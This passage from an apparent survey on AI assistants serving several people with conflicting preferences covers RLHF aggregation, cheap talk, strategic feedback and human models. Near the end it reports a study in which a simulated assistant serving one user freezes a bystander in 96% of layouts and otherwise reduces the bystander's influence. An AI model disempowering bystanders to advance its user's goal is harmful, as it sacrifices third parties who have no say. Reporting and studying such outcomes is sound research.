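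Amartya Sen pointed out that a rough comparison is often enough. In the example with Ann and Ben, A is better only if Ben's β is more than three times Ann's. A designer who is confident that neither person is more than twice as reliable as the other can therefore choose B.

Beyond the lack of evidence, there may be no fact about whose preferences are stronger. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman, 1995) criticises the theory that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. If nothing beyond their preferences determines how well off people are, it is unclear what fact the right multipliers would represent. If welfare also involves something else, such as how people feel, there may be a fact about whose loss is greater, but the assistant would have to measure more than choices to find it.

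### Pooling many people's choices

Developers who train language models with RLHF usually fit a single reward function to comparisons from many people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility this can lose when people want different things. They assume that everyone has the same β and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, which largely assumes away the problem of comparing the strength of Ann's preferences with Ben's. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

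Even with unlimited data, some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If people choose their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and this bound is about 2.34. The best option could therefore be more than twice as good, on average, as what the method chooses.

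The loss occurs because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. With β = 4.6, someone who values one option 1 unit more than the other chooses it 99% of the time, which is 49 percentage points above chance. Someone who values it only 0.01 units more chooses it about 1.15 points above chance. A hundred people with this weak preference would together gain as much from getting their preferred option as the first person would, but their choices shift the pooled data about 2.3 times as much.

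Gölz and colleagues build their worst case from this effect. Suppose 2.3% of people value one option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the rest value that option at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The first option has an average utility of about 0.023, and each of the others averages less than 0.01. Yet the population's choices split equally between every pair of options, so the pooled data can't be used to tell which option is better.

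If one person repeated each comparison many times, we could infer that person's utilities, up to a constant, from how often they chose each option, and the loss would disappear. The loss is also smaller when people choose more randomly. With β = 1, the bound is only 1.08, because choice probabilities are then almost linear in preferences.

Distortion also depends on the training method. When a model can move as far as necessary from its original behaviour, RLHF has a distortion of at most about 5.5 at β = 4.6. If the model has to stay close to that behaviour, as is usual in practice, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible bound in both settings. It looks for a random mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. These are worst-case results that all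 assume the same β for everyone. If people also differ in reliability by an unknown amount, the multipliers become a problem again.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

One remedy is to choose the multipliers by a rule. This amounts to choosing the weights for the weighted-sum planner, so the result is still a POMDP if everyone obeys. Alamdari and colleagues describe range normalisation, which gives each person's worst policy a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. This treats everyone equally in one sense, but someone who barely cares about the outcome gets as much influence as someone who cares a lot. A completely indifferent person has no range to rescale, so the rule must exclude them, yet the slightest preference would give them full weight.

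The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose A is worth 2 to Ann and 0 to Ben, while B is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If these are the only options, they tie after normalisation. Adding option C, which is worth −2 to Ann and 0 to Ben, changes Ann's normalised values to 1, 0.5 and 0. B then wins by 1.5 to 1, so adding an option that is bad for Ann makes the assistant choose against her.

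Variance normalisation, which divides each person's payoffs by their standard deviation across the options, can give a different answer from range normalisation. Suppose that, of four options, Ann likes only the first and Ben likes the second and third equally. Range normalisation produces a tie between the three options that somebody likes. Variance normalisation gives Ann's favourite a value of 2.3 and each of Ben's a value of 2, because Ann likes fewer options. We can't determine from behaviour which rule is right, because both use only information that doesn't depend on the multipliers.

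Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing people's reward scales by adapting voting rules to policies. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, so the set of all policies forms a geometric shape. A person's score for a policy is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies that person likes less. Multiplying the person's payoffs by 1,000 doesn't change this share. But the scores are no longer expected sums of rewards, and finding the best policy under some of these voting rules is computationally hard.

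### Money and ratings

Money seems to offer a common scale for the strength of preferences. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. This took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than choosing the better response. A model trained on these answers predicted new answers with 56% less error than a model trained on choices. This is good evidence that these amounts contain information about the strength of preferences that choices leave out.

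Behaviour does show how strongly a person prefers one thing relative to other things they value. The amount Ben would pay for a warm room is the value of warmth to him divided by the value of a euro to him. Multiplying all his payoffs by 7 multiplies both values by 7, so the amount stays the same. This is why payments can't be used to compare his preferences with someone else's. Suppose Ann would pay 20 euros for a cool room and Ben would pay 10 for a warm one. If Ben is poorer and a euro matters three times as much to him as to Ann, losing 10 euros is worse for him than losing 20 is for her, so his preference is stronger even though he would pay less. Fickinger and colleagues mention this difficulty for people with unequal wealth.

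Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra euro is worth the same, but they also divide each person's answers by the standard deviation of those answers. The comparison between people then comes from this division rather than from money. This is less of a problem for their purpose, because they want to learn a single developer's preferences and explicitly do not try to combine different people's.

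Asking people to rate how strongly they feel is simpler, but they use rating scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) describes raters who compress a 0–100 scale, stretch it or start from a different baseline. Pooling their scores produces a reward model for an average rater who may not resemble anyone. Having everyone rate the same few examples could correct for this, but only if we assume they feel equally strongly about those examples. Ratings also let people exaggerate, as in the temperature game.

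### The Nash product

Instead of adding the payoffs, the assistant could multiply them. The Nash product of a policy π is

V_1(π) × V_2(π) × … × V_N(π)

where none of the expected payoffs V_i(π) may be negative. Multiplying Ben's payoffs by 7 multiplies the product by 7 for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose the assistant can keep the room warm for a fraction x of the winter. Ann's payoff is 5(1 − x), and Ben's is 7x if he is keen on warmth. The sum of their payoffs is then largest when the room is always warm. If Ben's payoff is only x, the sum is largest when the room is always cool. The product of their payoffs is 35x(1 − x) if Ben is keen and 5x(1 − x) if he isn't, and both are largest at x = 1/2. An assistant that maximizes the product therefore doesn't need to know how Ben's payoffs compare with Ann's.

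Maximizing the product of people's rewards does depend on where each person's zero is set. If Ann got an extra 5 whatever happened, the product for a keen Ben would be (10 − 5x) × 7x, which is largest when the room is always warm. Alamdari and colleagues note that adding constants to people's rewards can change the outcome of such methods. The usual solution is to measure each person's gain relative to a fallback, such as what would happen without the assistant. Any constant then cancels, but somebody has to choose the fallback. If the fallback is a room that is always cool, Ann already has her best outcome, and any warming makes her worse off.

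The multipliers also cancel only if each person has a single multiplier. While the assistant is unsure what Ben wants, it has to average over several payoff functions he might have, and the scale of each can matter, as it did for the lone housemate.

The main drawback of the Nash product is that it isn't an expected sum of rewards, so the problem is no longer an ordinary POMDP. Keeping the room warm all winter gives Ann 0, and keeping it cool all winter gives Ben 0, so the product is 0 either way. If a coin toss decides between the two policies, Ann expects 2.5 and a keen Ben expects 3.5, so the product is 8.75. In a POMDP, the value of a coin toss between two policies is halfway between their values, which would be 0 here, so no single reward function can reproduce the Nash product.

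The best policy can still be found efficiently when a single planner knows everyone's rewards and can see the state. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the product in terms of how often a policy visits each state-action pair. In this setting, each V_i is linear in these frequencies, so maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the V_i, which is a convex optimisation problem. But standard planning methods need changes. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) makes the same point about a broader family of ways to combine several people's rewards.

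The problem becomes a POMDP again if the objective multiplies the totals that people actually receive in each run and then averages these products over runs. The state must include everyone's running total, so that the assistant can receive the product as a single reward at the end. But this is a different objective. The coin toss always leaves either Ann or Ben with 0, so its value is 0, while dividing the winter equally still gives 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75.

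## What several humans can credibly tell one assistant

In the temperature game, everyone's losses are already on a common scale, so the assistant needs to learn only the two housemates' favourite temperatures. The simplest way is to ask, but the housemates have a reason to exaggerate, so the assistant also has to decide how much to believe. Some messages remain informative even after everyone has taken the incentive to exaggerate into account.

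A message such as "I like it warm" is what economists call cheap talk. It doesn't bind the sender, can't be checked, and affects payoffs only through what the assistant concludes from it. In costly signalling, the sender takes an action that directly affects their own payoff. The action can be convincing if it would not be worthwhile for someone with different preferences. For example, turning up the dial lowered Ben's payoff by 2, and only a keen Ben could gain from it. The economist Michael Spence made costly signals famous, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information in other ways.

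### One human, with and without a bias

If a single human shares the assistant's payoff, cheap talk is enough, because the human can report θ honestly. This requires a separate message for every value of θ. With only K messages, the pair does best to divide the range of θ into K equal intervals and assign a message to each. The assistant then chooses the middle of the reported interval, and the expected loss is 1/(12K²), or about 0.0008 with ten messages.

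Now suppose the designer has told the assistant to save energy, so it aims for θ − 0.1. If it believed the housemate's reports, the housemate would report θ + 0.1 and get exactly θ. The assistant would then have to subtract another 0.1, the housemate would add another 0.1, and so on.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, a sender in this kind of conflict reports, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the truth. In the example, the housemate can say "cool" if θ is below 0.3 and "warm" otherwise. After "cool", θ averages 0.15, so the assistant chooses 0.05. After "warm", θ averages 0.65, so it chooses 0.55. A housemate at 0.3 is equally far from both temperatures, so everyone below 0.3 prefers to say "cool" and everyone above it prefers to say "warm".

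In general, let d be the constant difference between what the two sides want. If θ is uniform, each interval must be 4d longer than the one before. If the shortest of N intervals has length w, their total length is Nw + 2dN(N − 1). This must equal 1, and w must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

2dN(N − 1) < 1

Garrido-Merchán calculates that a bias of 0.05 allows at most three intervals, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the sender can convey nothing. A larger vocabulary doesn't raise these limits. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and gave a corrected proof.

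### The temperature game with messages

With two housemates, a bias arises even if the assistant has no aim of its own. If it believes one housemate's honest report, the expected temperature ends up closer to 1/2 than that housemate would like, unless their favourite temperature is exactly 1/2.

Two models from economics contain the temperature game as a special case. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies a firm whose headquarters listens to two division managers and then decides for both divisions. This becomes the temperature game if both divisions must get the same decision and each manager cares only about their own division. *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) allows any number of people and proves that complete honesty is never an equilibrium with two or more people.

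Partial honesty is possible, though. Suppose each housemate says "cool" if their favourite is below 1/2 and "warm" if it is above. The assistant interprets these words as 0.25 and 0.75 and chooses the average of the two reports. A housemate can then expect a temperature of 0.625 after saying "warm" and 0.375 after saying "cool". Everyone above 1/2 is closer to 0.625 and everyone below it is closer to 0.375, so nobody wants to lie. A housemate at 0.6 might like to exaggerate, but has no stronger word than "warm".

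More messages are possible if the cut-points between the intervals are in the right places. Let b_k be the position of the k-th cut-point relative to 1/2, so that it is negative on the cool side. The assistant takes the middle of the reported interval and gives it half the weight. Relative to 1/2, the message just below the cut-point leads to an expected temperature of (b_{k−1} + b_k)/4, and the message just above it leads to (b_k + b_{k+1})/4. A housemate exactly at the cut-point must be halfway between these two:

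b_k = (b_{k−1} + 2b_k + b_{k+1})/8, which simplifies to 6b_k = b_{k−1} + b_{k+1}

With three intervals, the ends of the range are at −1/2 and 1/2, and by symmetry b_2 = −b_1. This gives 6b_1 = −1/2 − b_1, so b_1 = −1/14 and the cut-points are 3/7 and 4/7.

The expected total loss is 1/12 plus the sum of w³/12 over the intervals, where w is the width of each interval. The 1/12 would remain even with complete honesty.

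| Messages | Cut-points | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.1667 |
| Two | 1/2 | 0.1042 |
| Three | 3/7 and 4/7 | 0.0967 |
| Four | 5/12, 1/2 and 7/12 | 0.0955 |
| Infinitely many | 0.414, 0.485, … and 0.586, 0.515, … | 0.0952 |
| Complete honesty (not an equilibrium) | None needed | 0.0833 |

With two messages, the loss is 10/96, the same as when both housemates exaggerate to an assistant that believes them. With three messages, the loss is lower.

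The intervals are shortest near the middle because housemates there have the least reason to exaggerate. Each interval is longer than the next one toward 1/2 by four times the distance between 1/2 and their shared cut-point. With four intervals, for example, the inner two each have length 1/12 and the outer two each have length 5/12.

Crawford and Sobel's model limits the number of intervals because the sender and receiver never want exactly the same thing. Alonso and colleagues prove that their model, in which the two sides agree at one point, has no such limit, and that the equilibrium with infinitely many intervals is the best one. But nearly all of those intervals are close to 1/2, and the two outermost ones contain 83% of possible preferences, so the loss hardly falls after the third message.

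The messages can be more precise if the housemates care about each other. If each gives the other's loss half the weight of their own, the formula by Alonso and colleagues implies that the lowest equilibrium loss falls from 0.0952 to about 0.0897.

They also compare talking to headquarters with talking to the other manager. In the housemate example, each person now has a separate room and dislikes a temperature difference between the rooms as much as an equally large departure from their favourite temperature. If an assistant controls both rooms, 10% of the initial variance in each person's preference remains unexplained after the messages. If the housemates talk to each other and then set their own thermostats, 18% remains. People reveal more to a benevolent assistant because its aims are closer to their own than the other housemate's are. This advantage disappears as keeping both rooms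 at the same temperature becomes more important.

All these results assume that everyone speaks once, at the same time. Alonso and colleagues note that several rounds of conversation can make further outcomes possible, and that the best way to organise those rounds was still unknown in 2008, even for one sender.

### Guessing which equilibrium people are playing

There is always what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If the assistant ignores the housemates, they may as well speak at random, and if they speak at random, it should ignore them.

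The assistant therefore can't work out what a word means from the rules of the game and the distribution of preferences. If both housemates say "warm", the assistant should choose 0.75 in the two-message equilibrium, 0.79 in the three-message one, and 0.5 if they are babbling. The table shows the loss from a wrong guess when there are two words.

| How the housemates use the words | Loss if the assistant takes them at their usual meaning | Loss if it ignores them |
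|---|---|---|
| "Warm" above 1/2, "cool" below | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| At random | 0.229 | 0.167 |
| "Cool" above 1/2, "warm" below | 0.354 | 0.167 |

People who share a language are unlikely to reverse the words, but babbling is a real danger for systems that learn to communicate from scratch. When training ends with an unused communication channel, the learning algorithm may have converged correctly to a babbling equilibrium, as Garrido-Merchán points out, and a bigger channel would not fix that.

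One reason to expect informative messages is that everyone benefits from them. Kawamura proves that, before people learn their preferences, both they and the decision maker expect to do better in an equilibrium with more intervals, but this doesn't guarantee that they will play it. A small penalty for lying may also help to narrow down the possible equilibria. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds a second kind of message to Sobel and Crawford's model, one in which misreporting lowers the sender's payoff. Kartik singles out one class of equilibria by using an extra criterion for what the receiver should infer from unexpected messages. This works even when the penalties are so small that the model is almost pure cheap talk.

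### Larger groups and yes-or-no questions

For N housemates, Kawamura's condition on the cut-points becomes

(4N − 2) b_k = b_{k−1} + b_{k+1}

With one person the factor is 2, so the intervals can all have the same length, and there can be any number of them. The factor rises to 6 with two people and 38 with ten. With ten people, the middle one of three intervals runs only from 0.487 to 0.513, so 97% of people send one of the two extreme messages. The factor grows because people in a larger group are more tempted to exaggerate.

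This affects how an assistant should interpret a questionnaire. Suppose it offers five answers, from "much cooler" to "much warmer". Kawamura gives the cut-points of an equilibrium with five messages, which imply the following:

| | Two housemates | Ten housemates |
|---|---|---|
| Give one of the two extreme answers | 83% | 97% |
| Give the middle answer | 2.4% | 0.07% |
| Average favourite of those who say "much warmer" | 0.79 | 0.76 |

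An assistant that assumed the five answers represented equal intervals would interpret "much warmer" as 0.9. The Edinburgh School of Economics' *Designing and interpreting customer reviews* applies the same reasoning to star ratings and recommends that readers discount one-star and five-star reviews more heavily and trust moderate ones more.

Almost everyone in a large group gives an extreme answer, so offering only two answers loses little. A yes-or-no question achieves 7/8 of the best equilibrium's improvement over silence with two housemates, and 39/40 with ten. Kawamura suggests that this may be why polls and public consultations so often ask people only whether they agree.

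The assistant still has to choose the right question. Suppose it asks two housemates whether their favourite temperature is above 0.7 and believes the answers. If human 2 is honest, human 1 can expect a temperature of 0.675 after "yes" and 0.425 after "no". Human 1 would therefore say "yes" with any favourite above 0.55, even though that answer is false for favourites up to 0.7.

If the assistant knows how preferences are distributed, asking a very large group hardly matters, because the average will be close to 1/2 anyway. Asking matters more when the assistant doesn't know whether the group it serves prefers warmer or cooler temperatures. In a model of this kind, Kawamura shows that complete honesty is still impossible, but an equilibrium with a yes-or-no question exists for any number of people. Kawamura (2013), in *Eliciting information from a large population*, finds that the decision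 maker cannot identify the true distribution of preferences even from an arbitrarily large sample.

### Cross-checking works for shared facts

The assistant can sometimes learn more if two people know the same fact. Suppose both housemates know whether the boiler can safely run at full power. One wants the assistant to believe that it can, and the other wants the assistant to believe that it can't. If their reports match, the assistant believes them. If they conflict, it switches off the heating and calls an engineer, which both housemates would hate. When one of them is honest, the other can't gain by lying, because a lie only causes a conflict. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to be honest, provided that switching off the heating is a sensible response when the assistant can't tell who is lying.

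Alonso and colleagues contrast their model with earlier ones by Krishna and Morgan (2001) and Battaglini (2002), in which a decision maker tries to extract information that several experts have all observed. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, allow the experts' observations to contain errors. They show that if the range of possible facts is large enough, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to revealing everything as those errors shrink.

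Cross-checking doesn't reveal the housemates' preferences in the same way, because only human i knows θ_i. If the preferences are independent, human 2's report contains no information about θ_1, so the assistant can't use it to check human 1's report.

Correlated preferences reduce exaggeration but don't eliminate it. In Kawamura's model with an unknown distribution, a person with favourite θ expects the others' favourites to average 1/4 + θ/2. If there are two housemates and the assistant believes their reports, a housemate whose favourite is 0.6 would report 0.65, compared with 0.7 if their preferences were independent.

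### Gibbard's theorem and demonstrations

So far, the assistant has chosen the best temperature given its beliefs. It could instead commit to a rule for turning people's actions into a decision. Ideally the rule would be straightforward, meaning that everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so nobody has to guess how others will behave.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that this is a very demanding requirement, even for rules that use chance. Apart from a technical condition, any straightforward rule must be a lottery over rules of two kinds:

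- In a unilateral rule, one person chooses from a set of outcomes or lotteries, and the others have no influence.
- In a duple rule, only two outcomes are possible.

Random dictatorship is a lottery over unilateral rules, while drawing two temperatures at random and letting the household vote between them is a lottery over duple rules.

In their December paper, Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem to robots that learn from demonstrations. With finitely many states, actions and steps, each person can demonstrate only finitely many courses of action. The robot turns the N demonstrations into a probability distribution over what it will do. The theorem covers any such procedure because it doesn't require people's strategies to look like votes. So a more sophisticated method of inferring preferences can't, in general, make honest demonstration everyone's best strategy unless one person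 decides or only two outcomes are possible.

The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences and that the robot doesn't use payments. Without these assumptions, other rules are possible, such as taking the median. Fickinger and colleagues instead drop the assumption that a demonstration has no consequences of its own.

### Demonstrations that people have to live with

A person who shows a robot how to arrange the kitchen may have to cook in that kitchen for a while. Fickinger and colleagues represent this by letting human i maximise

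κ × (payoff from human i's own demonstration) + (expected payoff from what the robot then does)

where κ measures how much the demonstration itself matters. (The paper writes it as β.) Suppose every course of action is worth a whole number between 0 and M to each person. Anyone who demonstrates something other than a favourite course of action loses at least κ. The robot's response can make up at most M of this loss, so if κ > M, misleading it never pays, whatever rule it uses. The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step, but if the robot acts for several steps, M should be the largest possible total.

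If payoffs don't have to be whole numbers, the required κ depends on the least someone can lose by departing from their favourite. Someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing by lying, so κ may have to be very large.

Even a modest stake in one's own vote can make honesty the better choice. Suppose three people choose between options A, B and C by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. The first person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and expects one of the others to vote for B and the other for C. An honest vote for A leads to a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for B gives this person 0.4, so voting for B is better. But if everyone also has to live with the option they voted for, and this counts as much as the result, honesty is better, because it yields 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 while a vote for B yields 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculate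 that with three voters and three options, this stake reduces the share of possible preferences for which strategic voting can help from 1/3 to 1/9.

Another way to raise the stake is to make the demonstration phase longer. In Fickinger and colleagues' July paper, people repeatedly choose actions while the robot watches, and the robot then acts once. Suppose someone's best action is worth 1 and the next best 0.9. With 50 demonstrations, choosing something else more than ten times loses more than 1, which is more than the robot's single action could make up for. With a longer phase, the person would have to be honest in an even larger share of the demonstrations. But the robot can't serve the whole group while individuals are demonstrating, so a longer phase makes the group wait longer for its help. And if the robot will act for years after a week of demonstrations, its behaviour will matter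 far more to people than the demonstrations did.

In the December paper's simulated grid world, the strategic human had an incentive to be honest once κ was above 100, and the total payoff then rose significantly. The paper also suggests that the chatbot Tay wouldn't have learned racist remarks if it had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous Twitter posts, because profanity on a work account would have had consequences for the user.

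Honest demonstrations still show only what each person likes best, which may not be enough to find the action with the highest total payoff. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot reward each person only the first time they choose a given action. Because people prefer rewards sooner, they start with their favourite and work down, revealing their whole ranking. The robot gives an action 1 point for each person who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for third and so on, then chooses an action with probability proportional to its points. With M actions, the best possible total payoff is at most on the order of √(M log M) times the expected total, which is a weak guarantee when there are many actions.

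### Strategic feedback in model training

In RLHF, judgements usually have no direct consequences for the people who make them, so these judgements are much closer to cheap talk than to demonstrations that require a sacrifice.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several problems with collecting feedback: raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and the platform's hiring process determines who they are.

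Many common methods give raters an incentive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that a single reward model that ignores differences between raters implicitly uses a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, this rule gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely put A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

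A rater can also exaggerate the strength of a preference without reversing it. If someone who would naturally choose the preferred response 73% of the time deliberately chose it 95% of the time, a method that uses the Boltzmann model with the same β for everyone would infer a preference three times as strong. The rater can do this only over many comparisons, because a single choice between two options leaves no room to exaggerate.

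Kleine Buening and colleagues model misreporting in a similar way. Each rater cares about the resulting policy and answers as if they had a different reward function. They show that two existing methods for raters with diverse preferences are open to manipulation. One maximises estimated average welfare, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the payoff of whoever is worst off.

The temperature game shows why protecting the worst-off person doesn't prevent exaggeration. To minimise the largest loss, the assistant chooses the midpoint between the lowest and highest reports. If three housemates have favourites of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and report honestly, it chooses 0.4. The third housemate can get 0.6 by reporting 1.

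Limited data can give raters a reason to lie even when the underlying rule is strategyproof, because errors in the estimated preferences can change the result. For the median-based method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, the bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The comparisons also have to cover all the policies that a lie could lead to, not only the best one. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't address this estimation problem and instead study rules that take people's reported preferences as given.

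Kleine Buening and colleagues also discuss a method by Hao and Duan that identifies the most accurate rater over time and adjusts the raters' weights to reward truthful answers. This could work for questions of fact, such as whether a computer program runs. But if raters disagree only about how they want the model to behave, there is no common standard for measuring their accuracy.

How much this matters in practice depends on who gives the feedback. A paid rater who will never use the model has little to gain by manipulating it, and may more often be careless than strategic. Users who rate an assistant they rely on every day have a much stronger motive to manipulate it, as do political groups or companies that want it to favour them.

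## Modelling the humans as noisy instead of strategic

Many of the difficulties so far arise because the humans act with the assistant's response in mind. A designer can avoid them by assuming that each human follows a fixed rule, makes random mistakes, and ignores what the assistant might conclude. The assistant is then the only decision maker, and the game becomes a POMDP again.

### Turning the humans into part of the environment

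The usual rule is the Boltzmann-rational one. Human i picks action a_i with probability

P(a_i | s, θ_i) ∝ exp(β_i × Q_i(s, a_i; θ_i))

Here Q_i is the total payoff human i can expect after taking a_i in state s, and β_i is human i's reliability. To keep the rule fixed, the designer has to calculate Q_i without using the assistant's plan, for example as if human i lived alone. Otherwise, as Malik and colleagues point out, the human's behaviour would change with the assistant's plan, and the problem would no longer be an ordinary POMDP.

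For one human, this is the hidden-goal model that Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) introduced in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. The person's rule can be any function of the state and the goal, and it doesn't have to be a good one. With N humans, the POMDP has these parts:

- The hidden state is (s, θ_1, …, θ_N), an element of S × Θ_1 × … × Θ_N.
- The only actions are the assistant's.
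- The observation is what the humans did and the next state.
- The reward is the weighted sum w_1R_1 + … + w_NR_N.

After the humans act, the assistant updates its belief by

b′(θ_1, …, θ_N) ∝ b(θ_1, …, θ_N) × P(a_1 | s, θ_1) × … × P(a_N | s, θ_N)

The coordinator's update ruled preferences out completely, but this one only makes them more or less likely, because any action could be a mistake.

Suppose two housemates each set the radiator in their own bedroom to warm or cool, and the assistant then heats the shared living room. Each housemate is equally likely to prefer either temperature, and a bedroom at the right setting is worth 1 more to them than one at the wrong setting. If β_1 = 1 and β_2 = 3, human 1 chooses the right setting 73% of the time and human 2 does so 95% of the time. One evening, human 1 chooses warm and human 2 chooses cool. Each combination of preferences started at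 0.25, and the new belief is:

| Human 1 prefers | Human 2 prefers | Likelihood of what they did | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Cool | 0.73 × 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cool | Cool | 0.27 × 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Warm | Warm | 0.73 × 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Cool | Warm | 0.27 × 0.05 | 0.01 |

Suppose the right temperature in the living room is worth 4 to human 1 and 3 to human 2, with equal weights. A warm living room then has an expected total of 4 × 0.73 + 3 × 0.05, or about 3.1, while a cool one has 3.9. The assistant chooses cool, although warm would be better for the most likely combination of preferences. If both housemates make the same choices the next evening, the assistant becomes more confident that human 1 prefers warm, and warm then has the slightly higher expected total, 3.53 to 3.47.

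The assumption replaces two of the four premises behind the one-human reduction. The humans no longer have to be willing to follow prescriptions (the second premise), because the formula already describes what they do. The assistant knows the rules in use (the fourth), because the designer wrote them down. Private information must still consist of fixed parameters. The assistant no longer needs to share an objective with the humans; it needs only a single objective of its own, which the weights provide.

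### What becomes easier and what stays hard

The assistant can again play optimally using only its belief and the current state. In any finite game, a best policy exists for each choice of weights, and standard POMDP solvers can search for it. The circular dependence between beliefs and strategies also disappears, because the assistant can interpret a turn of the dial without knowing what Ben expects the assistant to do.

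The problem can still be hard with one human. Fern and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete even if the world contains no randomness, whereas POMDPs without randomness are only NP-complete. In their proof, the assistant and the person take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The person's hidden goal is to make one randomly chosen clause true, but they set their variables by tossing a coin. The assistant therefore learns nothing about the goal from their actions, and can be sure of success only if it can make every clause true however the coins fall. The researchers call such cases pathological, because real people's actions usually hint at what they want.

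The number of possible hidden states grows exponentially with the number of people. With ten possible favourite temperatures, six housemates have a million combinations of preferences. If their preferences are independent at the start, the assistant can again store a separate list of ten probabilities for each person and calculate the expected sum for tonight from the six lists. Planning ahead is harder, because the value of waiting for more evidence depends on all six lists at once.

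The designer also has to list the possible preferences in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) criticises existing assistance games for this, because people who talk to a language model can bring up goals that nobody listed. The designer still chooses the weights, and also has to supply either β_i or the scale of human i's payoffs, because behaviour reveals only their product.

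Other features of the human can go into the hidden state. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates what its user currently believes and how limited their thinking is, then decides whether to suggest an action, remind them of something or do nothing. The assistant has more to infer, but the problem still has one decision maker and only one user.

### A fixed human model at scale

Laidlaw and colleagues showed that planning against a fixed human model can work on a large problem with one human. Their Minecraft world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with more than 20,000 possible actions for a player. The reward is +1 for each correct change to the house and −1 for each incorrect one. They first trained a model of the human on recordings of real players, then kept it fixed and searched for the assistant's best response to it.

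PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly failed. The assistant's early guesses about the house were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next move, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan. They tested the assistants on houses that had not appeared in training:

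| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best variant of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Real players rated the final AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when playing alone.

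A fixed human model therefore worked well, but it was not the Boltzmann one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality. The Boltzmann model finished 96% of the house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. It also predicted their individual actions very badly, with a cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) of 12.2. A model that only imitated recorded players scored 1.9 but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which scored 2.0 and finished 44% in five minutes. The POMDP works with any fixed rule for the human's actions, so a designer can replace the formula with a learned model like this one. The rule can even depend on the history of play, because the assistant has seen that history too.

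A poor model of the human can cancel the benefit of having an assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates humans who are still learning which option they like best. An assistant that modelled this learning correctly helped most of them, but one that treated them as experts who make random mistakes could leave them worse off than no assistant.

### Two humans, only one of them served

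No comparable experiment seems to exist in which an assistant plans for several humans with hidden, conflicting preferences. The closest work is *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), which uses small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. The assistant can move boxes that block people's paths. Both humans are simulated and follow fixed planning rules, so neither tries to influence the assistant.

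The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the world three steps later, and compared this with the effect when the assistant acted at random. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it reduced the bystander's influence in 49% to 61% of layouts, depending on how it could move the boxes. When it could also freeze the bystander for three steps, it did so in 96% of layouts. The researchers suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way.

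This assistant in effect gives the bystander a weight of zero. Yang and colleagues also tried equal weights, using an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's influence. They tested it in 106 layouts where maximising only the user's influence had harmed the bystander. Equal weights increased the bystander's influence in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell. One planner can therefore handle two fixed humans, at least in a small world, but the result depends heavily on the weights. The researchers did not test what happens if the bystander adapts, and leave that for future work.

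### Why the assumption is safe with a shared payoff

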